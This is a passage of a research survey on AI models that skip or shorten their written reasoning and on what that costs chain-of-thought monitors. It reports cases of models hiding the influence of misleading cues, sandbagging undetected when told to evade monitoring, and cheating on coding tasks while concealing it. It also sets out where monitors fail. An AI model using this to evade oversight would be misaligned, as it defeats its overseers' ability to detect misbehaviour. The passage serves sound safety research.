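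Published systems range between these extremes. On one dataset, AdaptR1 always reasoned at the second step and never at the first, which looks like a routine. EVAThink reasoned far more often when the video showed less of the evidence, so its choice is more informative. But the model makes this choice before it writes the trace, so at best the choice reflects how useful traces were on similar inputs in training, and the trace it then writes may not help.

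A trace that helps the model reach its answer can also leave out a cause of that answer. Suppose a model needs written arithmetic to work out a total from a chart, and a mark on the chart leads it to read the wrong bar. The arithmetic determines the answer, but the trace may never mention the mark.

### When the model has to write

The case for trusting a trace is strongest when the model can't solve the problem without one. A single pass through the layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps, so if the model solves a problem that needs more, some of the computation must have passed through the text.

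In BedBench's image tests, Qwen3.5-27B was about twice as accurate at naming an object's most common colours when it received its own counts as text, so the written counts contributed to the better answers.

The number of answers the argument covers is harder to establish. On AITZ, Wang and colleagues' model chose the right type of action 74% of the time when trained to reason and 58% when trained to answer directly. The steps that only the reasoning model got right therefore make up at least 16% of all steps, the gap between the two scores, and at most 42%, the direct model's total error rate. That is between 22% and 57% of the reasoning model's correct choices. On the rest of those choices, the direct model was also correct, without a trace.

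Even that range may be too generous, because a wrong direct answer doesn't prove that the model needed to write out its reasoning. The model may have failed because it has had little practice at answering directly, as Li, Zhong and colleagues' comparison suggests. A fair test would train the model to answer directly and give it many attempts at each problem. The argument would then apply only to problems the model still almost never solved.

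The argument from necessity also depends on the input. A problem may be too hard to solve without written reasoning, but if someone adds a hint, the model can copy the hinted answer and write a derivation around it. It can do the same with an answer it remembers. The argument therefore gives the least assurance when a shortcut is available, which is the situation planted cues are meant to detect.

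Even a trace that contains the whole calculation starts from numbers produced by the layers that process the image. If the model writes that a bar stands at 40 and calculates from there, the trace shows how it used that number but not why it read the bar as 40.

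## What can an observer still detect when reasoning is skipped?

When a vision-language model leaves its reasoning block empty, an observer can still read the input, the answer and any actions the model took, such as taps on a phone screen. Someone who runs the model can also examine its activations. How much the observer loses depends on what a trace would have added. Most of the evidence on this loss comes from text-only models, and almost all of it concerns traces that were short or that researchers withheld from the monitor, rather than traces that the model itself skipped.

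### What a trace adds to actions and answers

The broadest comparison is OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which includes 13 evaluations, mostly on text tasks. Each tests whether a monitor (another language model) can detect something about a model's behaviour. Intervention evaluations change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect that the change altered the answer. Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can detect behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

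The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears cases that don't. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that is right 90% of the time in both groups scores 0.81.

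Intervention evaluations need to correct for the fact that a model may choose the hinted answer for other reasons. Suppose it picks option D 20% of the time without a hint and 60% with a hint pointing to D. The hint then accounts for only two thirds of the D answers, so a monitor that flags two thirds of them may have caught every answer the hint caused.

Noise can also distort measurements of monitorability. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and its researchers at first kept every question on which the intervention seemed to have an effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that chance alone makes an intervention with no effect look effective on about half the questions. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether to keep a question and score the monitor on the rest. With this change, an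 apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be mostly noise.

In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning trace than with only the actions and outputs. Their performance also improved faster with added effort when they could read the trace. One exception was a test of whether a model's ethical judgments shift towards the user's views, where monitorability was very low.

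Some misbehaviour is easy to detect without a reasoning trace. In *A False Average* (2026), a text-based study of models that cheated on tasks by running commands, a monitor that read only the commands flagged 126 of 127 cheats. But commands rarely show why a model did something, and a monitor has even less evidence when a vision-language model answers a question about a picture with a single number.

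A monitor may need little written reasoning if it can do the task itself. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies large numbers and omits the step 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can do that step can still follow it. Likewise, a monitor given a picture of three solids can count them and confirm the model's answer. But it can't tell from that answer whether a mark on the picture would have changed it, because counting the solids doesn't show what influenced the model.

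### A smaller model that thinks for longer

OpenAI also found that models with longer reasoning traces tend to be easier to monitor, which suggests a trade between reasoning length and the computing power spent on initial training. It trained a family of text models that differed up to a hundredfold in that computing power, and gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability between models of equal ability.

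A smaller model at higher effort could often match a larger model at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its work can take place in its activations. The smaller model has to write more to get the same result. Developers who choose the smaller model pay for more computation while it runs or accept slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

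The evidence for the trade is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The comparison also leaves out the longer wait for an answer, which is one of the main reasons for skipping reasoning. A small vision-language model may also be unable to use a reasoning trace. In Li, Zhong and colleagues' experiments, most of what the 2B model wrote contributed nothing to its answers.

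### Shorter traces

OpenAI saw no material loss of monitorability in two of its large reinforcement learning runs, but it warned that limits on reasoning length give models an incentive to reason less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three such limits on three text-only models trained on 2,223 competition mathematics problems.

ThinkPrune cuts off every training response at a fixed length and scores what is left, so it penalizes only responses that exceed that length. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes responses that are longer or shorter. The group length penalty rewards a correct response for being shorter than the model's other responses to the same problem. Counting L1's three target lengths separately, there were 15 combinations of model and training setup.

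By the prediction measure described earlier, faithfulness fell in 11 of the 15. The change correlated strongly with how consistently the model answered (0.87) and more weakly with trace length (0.46).

One of their tests, on predicting diabetes from patient records, shows how this can happen. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1 at 1,000 tokens, it answered yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its traces still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose. In another case, the group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and faithfulness rose slightly.

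Monitorability held up better. When the models adjusted their advice to suit a user's politics, the monitorability score never fell by more than 0.08, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened by describing the user and relating the answer to their views.

Misleading remarks in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour answer A, became harder to detect under the tightest target, 512 tokens. The detection score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The score is the product of two rates, so if the two were equal, each would have dropped from about 93% to 79%.

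The remark's influence became hidden in different ways. After training, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the remark in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, so it looked like confirmation instead of a cause. How much the reasoning was shortened mattered more than its final length. Olmo3-7B at 512 tokens still wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

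Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing traces above a fixed length. In realistic tasks, monitorability fell mainly under heavy compression, and for only one of the two kinds of influence. A mild penalty leaves room for the sentence that names an influence, but a severe one may not. Kaufmann's prediction therefore seems right about the direction of the risk but too general for realistic tasks.

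### No trace at all

A short reasoning trace can still contain the one sentence a monitor needs, unlike an empty one. Average trace length may not distinguish shortening from skipping. A model that writes 300 tokens on every input has the same average as one that writes 1,000 tokens on 30% of inputs and none on the rest, but the second model leaves a monitor no reasoning to read on 70% of inputs.

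Nobody appears to have directly tested, in published work, how skipping reasoning affects monitoring. Researchers could do this by planting cues in the inputs of a model that chooses whether to reason, then comparing how often a monitor detects them when the model is free to choose and when it is required to reason.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) provides the closest indirect evidence. It studies text-only models that reason in a few internal states instead of words, so a monitor has to probe the model's activations or translate those states back into text. On mathematics and question answering, how well a monitor could detect that a model relied on a hint depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. An observer with access to the internals may therefore lose less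 from a missing trace than one who sees only answers. But these models have a separate reasoning stage to probe, which a model that skips its reasoning lacks.

OpenAI's newest models show that monitorability also depends on more than output length. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes another OpenAI finding, that Astra can complete a greatly expanded set of tasks without any trace.

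*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that the longest tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning take a person 15 to 40 minutes, though the limit could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The figure for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning trace. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary text, and infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A model with adaptive thinking is also most likely to produce no reasoning trace on those tasks.

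### Which cases lose their traces

An invented example shows why the overall skip ratio is a poor guide to the loss. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad cases when there is a trace and 30% when there isn't. If s is the share of bad cases in which the model skips its reasoning, the monitor catches

detection = 0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × s

The monitor catches 75% of all bad cases if the model skips reasoning on 10% of them, and 50% if the model skips reasoning on 60%. The table applies these rates to two models that each process 10,000 inputs, 100 of them bad.

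| Model | Bad cases skipped | Other inputs skipped | Overall skip ratio | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 of 100 | 4,990 of 9,900 | 50% | 75 |
| D | 60 of 100 | 4,940 of 9,900 | 50% | 50 |

Bad cases are rare, so they barely affect the overall ratio.

Misbehaviour can be more or less likely than other behaviour to occur without a reasoning trace, depending on its kind. An elaborate deception may require planning, and a model that needs to plan in writing will leave a trace. But following a misleading label on a chart takes no planning, and if the label makes the question look easier, the model may be especially likely to skip its reasoning when the label misleads it.

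The example probably overstates the loss in one respect, because it assumes that the missing traces would have been as useful as the others. Suppose traces for D's 60 skipped cases would have been so brief and uninformative that the monitor caught only 40% of those cases. Always reasoning would then have raised D's total from 50 to 56, not to 80.

An input that is easy for the model can still be important to check. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) describes a driving model that learned to skip reasoning in simple traffic scenes. Even in the simplest scenes of a driving benchmark, about 2% of its planned paths left the drivable area. Someone investigating such an error would want a reasoning trace, but the scene's difficulty would not have led the model to write one. Training that rewards only accuracy and brevity does not account for how serious an error would be or who might need to explain it.

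### What users of commercial products see

Anyone who runs an open model such as R-4B can read its full trace. Commercial products show less. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's API never returns the raw trace. It can return a summary written by a different model, but on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, developers get the summary only if they ask for it.

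*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, according to documentation checked in May 2026, OpenAI also provided summaries instead of raw reasoning traces. Google showed the thinking process in its Agent Studio console but gave programs an encrypted version.

Hidden traces make skips harder to count. When Anthropic's interface hides a trace, the response contains an empty thinking block along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning. When the model skips its reasoning, the response contains no thinking block. A program that counted empty blocks, as it could for TON, would therefore count every hidden trace as a skip and miss every real skip. Anthropic also charges for the full trace whether or not it's visible.

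Even when a model reasons, a user who sees only its answers can miss what influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open text models, found that when the reasoning trace acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint, the answer omitted it 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of the cases that a hint influenced, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged it.

When a model skips reasoning, users who couldn't have read the trace anyway lose nothing more, but the developer's own monitors have no trace to check. OpenAI, for example, now monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and it modelled this monitoring on an internal system that reads full traces.

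### Recording the decision and asking again

The easiest remedy is to record, for every response, whether the model reasoned, along with the model version and settings. Once bad cases are found, a developer can use these records to calculate the share in which the model skipped reasoning, though the records can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote.

That calculation underestimates the skip ratio if the bad cases come from a monitor, because a monitor catches a larger share of the bad cases that have traces. With model D, it would catch 32 of the 40 bad cases with traces and 18 of the 60 without. The skip ratio among those 50 would be 36%, although the true figure is 60%. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer has to find bad cases in a way that doesn't depend on traces, such as having people check a random sample.

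A developer can also rerun skipped inputs with thinking on. For TON on CLEVR, rerunning a random tenth of the pictures would raise the average from 28 tokens to about 51, still well below the 227 tokens used by the model that always reasons. Rerunning every skipped input would use most of the tokens that skipping saved, though users would still get their first answers quickly.

The new trace comes from a new response, however, and doesn't record how the model produced the first. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared text-only models' decisions to comply with or refuse a request. The models made the same decision with thinking on and off for between 70% and 97% of prompts. For the other prompts, a rerun would produce a trace for a decision the model hadn't made the first time. Even when the decisions match, the model may have reached them differently.

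An observer can ask the model follow-up questions about its first answer. OpenAI tried questions such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the reasoning trace the model wrote while answering them. Monitorability improved, especially when the model had originally reasoned at low effort, and improved further when researchers repeated the question. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply.

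OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they may not fully apply to skipped reasoning. Its models could look back at a trace they had already written, whereas a model that skipped reasoning has only its input and answer. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the answer, so outside observers may not be able to use the method at all.

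When a model skips reasoning, an observer may learn more about its answer by changing the input and leaving the reasoning block empty than by generating a new trace. An observer who suspects that a mark on a picture influenced the answer can remove the mark and run the model several times in the same mode, much as *Counterfactual Tests* removed objects. However, the observer has to suspect something specific, while a trace can reveal an influence that nobody thought to look for.

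### Requiring traces before important actions

Developers could require a trace whenever an error would be serious, even when the input looks easy. A phone assistant, for example, might skip its reasoning when it scrolls but not when it pays for something. In the invented example, suppose such a rule restored traces in half of the bad cases where model D skipped its reasoning. If those traces were as useful as the others, the number of bad cases caught would rise from 50 to 65.

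The model outputs the mode token before the action, so the software can't use the action to decide whether to require reasoning at that point. Either the rule for requiring reasoning has to depend on the situation, such as the presence of a payment screen, or the software has to hold the proposed action and run the model again with reasoning on.

Product settings can work against such a rule. On Anthropic models that let a developer force a tool call, the forced response starts with the call and contains no thinking block, so an observer has no reasoning trace for that action. Several of Anthropic's newest models don't accept forced calls. Developers can't turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, but under adaptive thinking a model may still skip it for a simple request and leave no trace.

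The benefit of requiring a trace is also uncertain, because on easy inputs the trace may have little to do with the answer, and on some tasks reasoning lowers accuracy. Still, when a model follows a misleading cue, the trace sometimes reveals this, even if the model didn't need the trace to answer. For actions that are hard to reverse, requiring a trace is therefore probably worth the extra tokens.

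### Measuring coverage

Emmons and colleagues offer a way to check whether traces still contain the reasoning an answer required. A language model grades each trace for coverage from 0 to 4. A trace gets 0 if it contains none of the necessary steps, and 4 if a person with the user's expertise could reach the same answer from it without working out anything substantial themselves. They include only correct answers to difficult problems, so that the model's confusion doesn't lower its coverage score. In late 2025, five text reasoning models averaged between 95% and 99% of the maximum score.

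Coverage is easy to measure, but an average score can hide skipping if the grader receives only responses that have traces. Suppose a model writes perfect traces for 90% of the hard problems it solves and none for the rest. Its average score is 4.0 if the developer leaves out the empty blocks and 3.6 if the developer counts them as zero. For a model with adaptive thinking, the second figure is the useful one, provided the problems are hard for that model.

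A high score on Emmons and colleagues' measure doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch misbehaviour. They recommend using the measure as an early warning, alongside tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish several such measures together: qualified outsiders' access to raw traces and architecture details, readability, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that evades monitoring, and how much traces improve detection. When they audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026, at least one company reported each measure, but none reported all five. The five do not include a skip ratio, which outsiders would need to judge how often the other measures apply.

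### Training a model to write more useful traces

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed to repair traces through an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Their reward measures how much a trace reveals about the output that follows it:

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × log [π(o_i | x, z_i) / mean over k of π(o_i | x, z_k)]

Here x is the prompt, z_i is a trace, o_i is the output that follows it, and |o_i| is the output's length. The mean covers all the traces the model sampled for x. The reward is high when an output is much more probable after its own trace than after the others. A vague trace that could precede any answer gets a reward of about zero. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to deceive. Another constraint limits changes in what the model outputs after a given trace, which makes it harder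 for the model to invent a private code.

Researchers first trained a text model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter traces. On a set of difficult science questions, its combined score for coverage and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. It transferred less well to competition mathematics, where it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

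The method had a larger effect on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide it. A monitor's detection rate for the cheats rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheats. The model also cheated in fewer cases, 26.6% compared with 86.3%.

The drop in cheating is welcome, but it shows that the training changed what the model did as well as what it disclosed. The reward doesn't favour either change over the other. The method can also use up the tokens that skipping reasoning is meant to save. On ethical questions that included a cue, the average trace from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, grew from 35 sentences to 78.

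Anwar and colleagues didn't test a model that chooses whether to reason, but their formula implies that the reward wouldn't encourage such a model to start writing traces for a kind of input where it always skips them. If every response sampled for a question has an empty block, all the traces are identical. Each output is then as probable after its own trace as after any other, so every reward is zero. The developer would first have to get some written traces into the sample, much as thought dropout got empty blocks into TON's samples.
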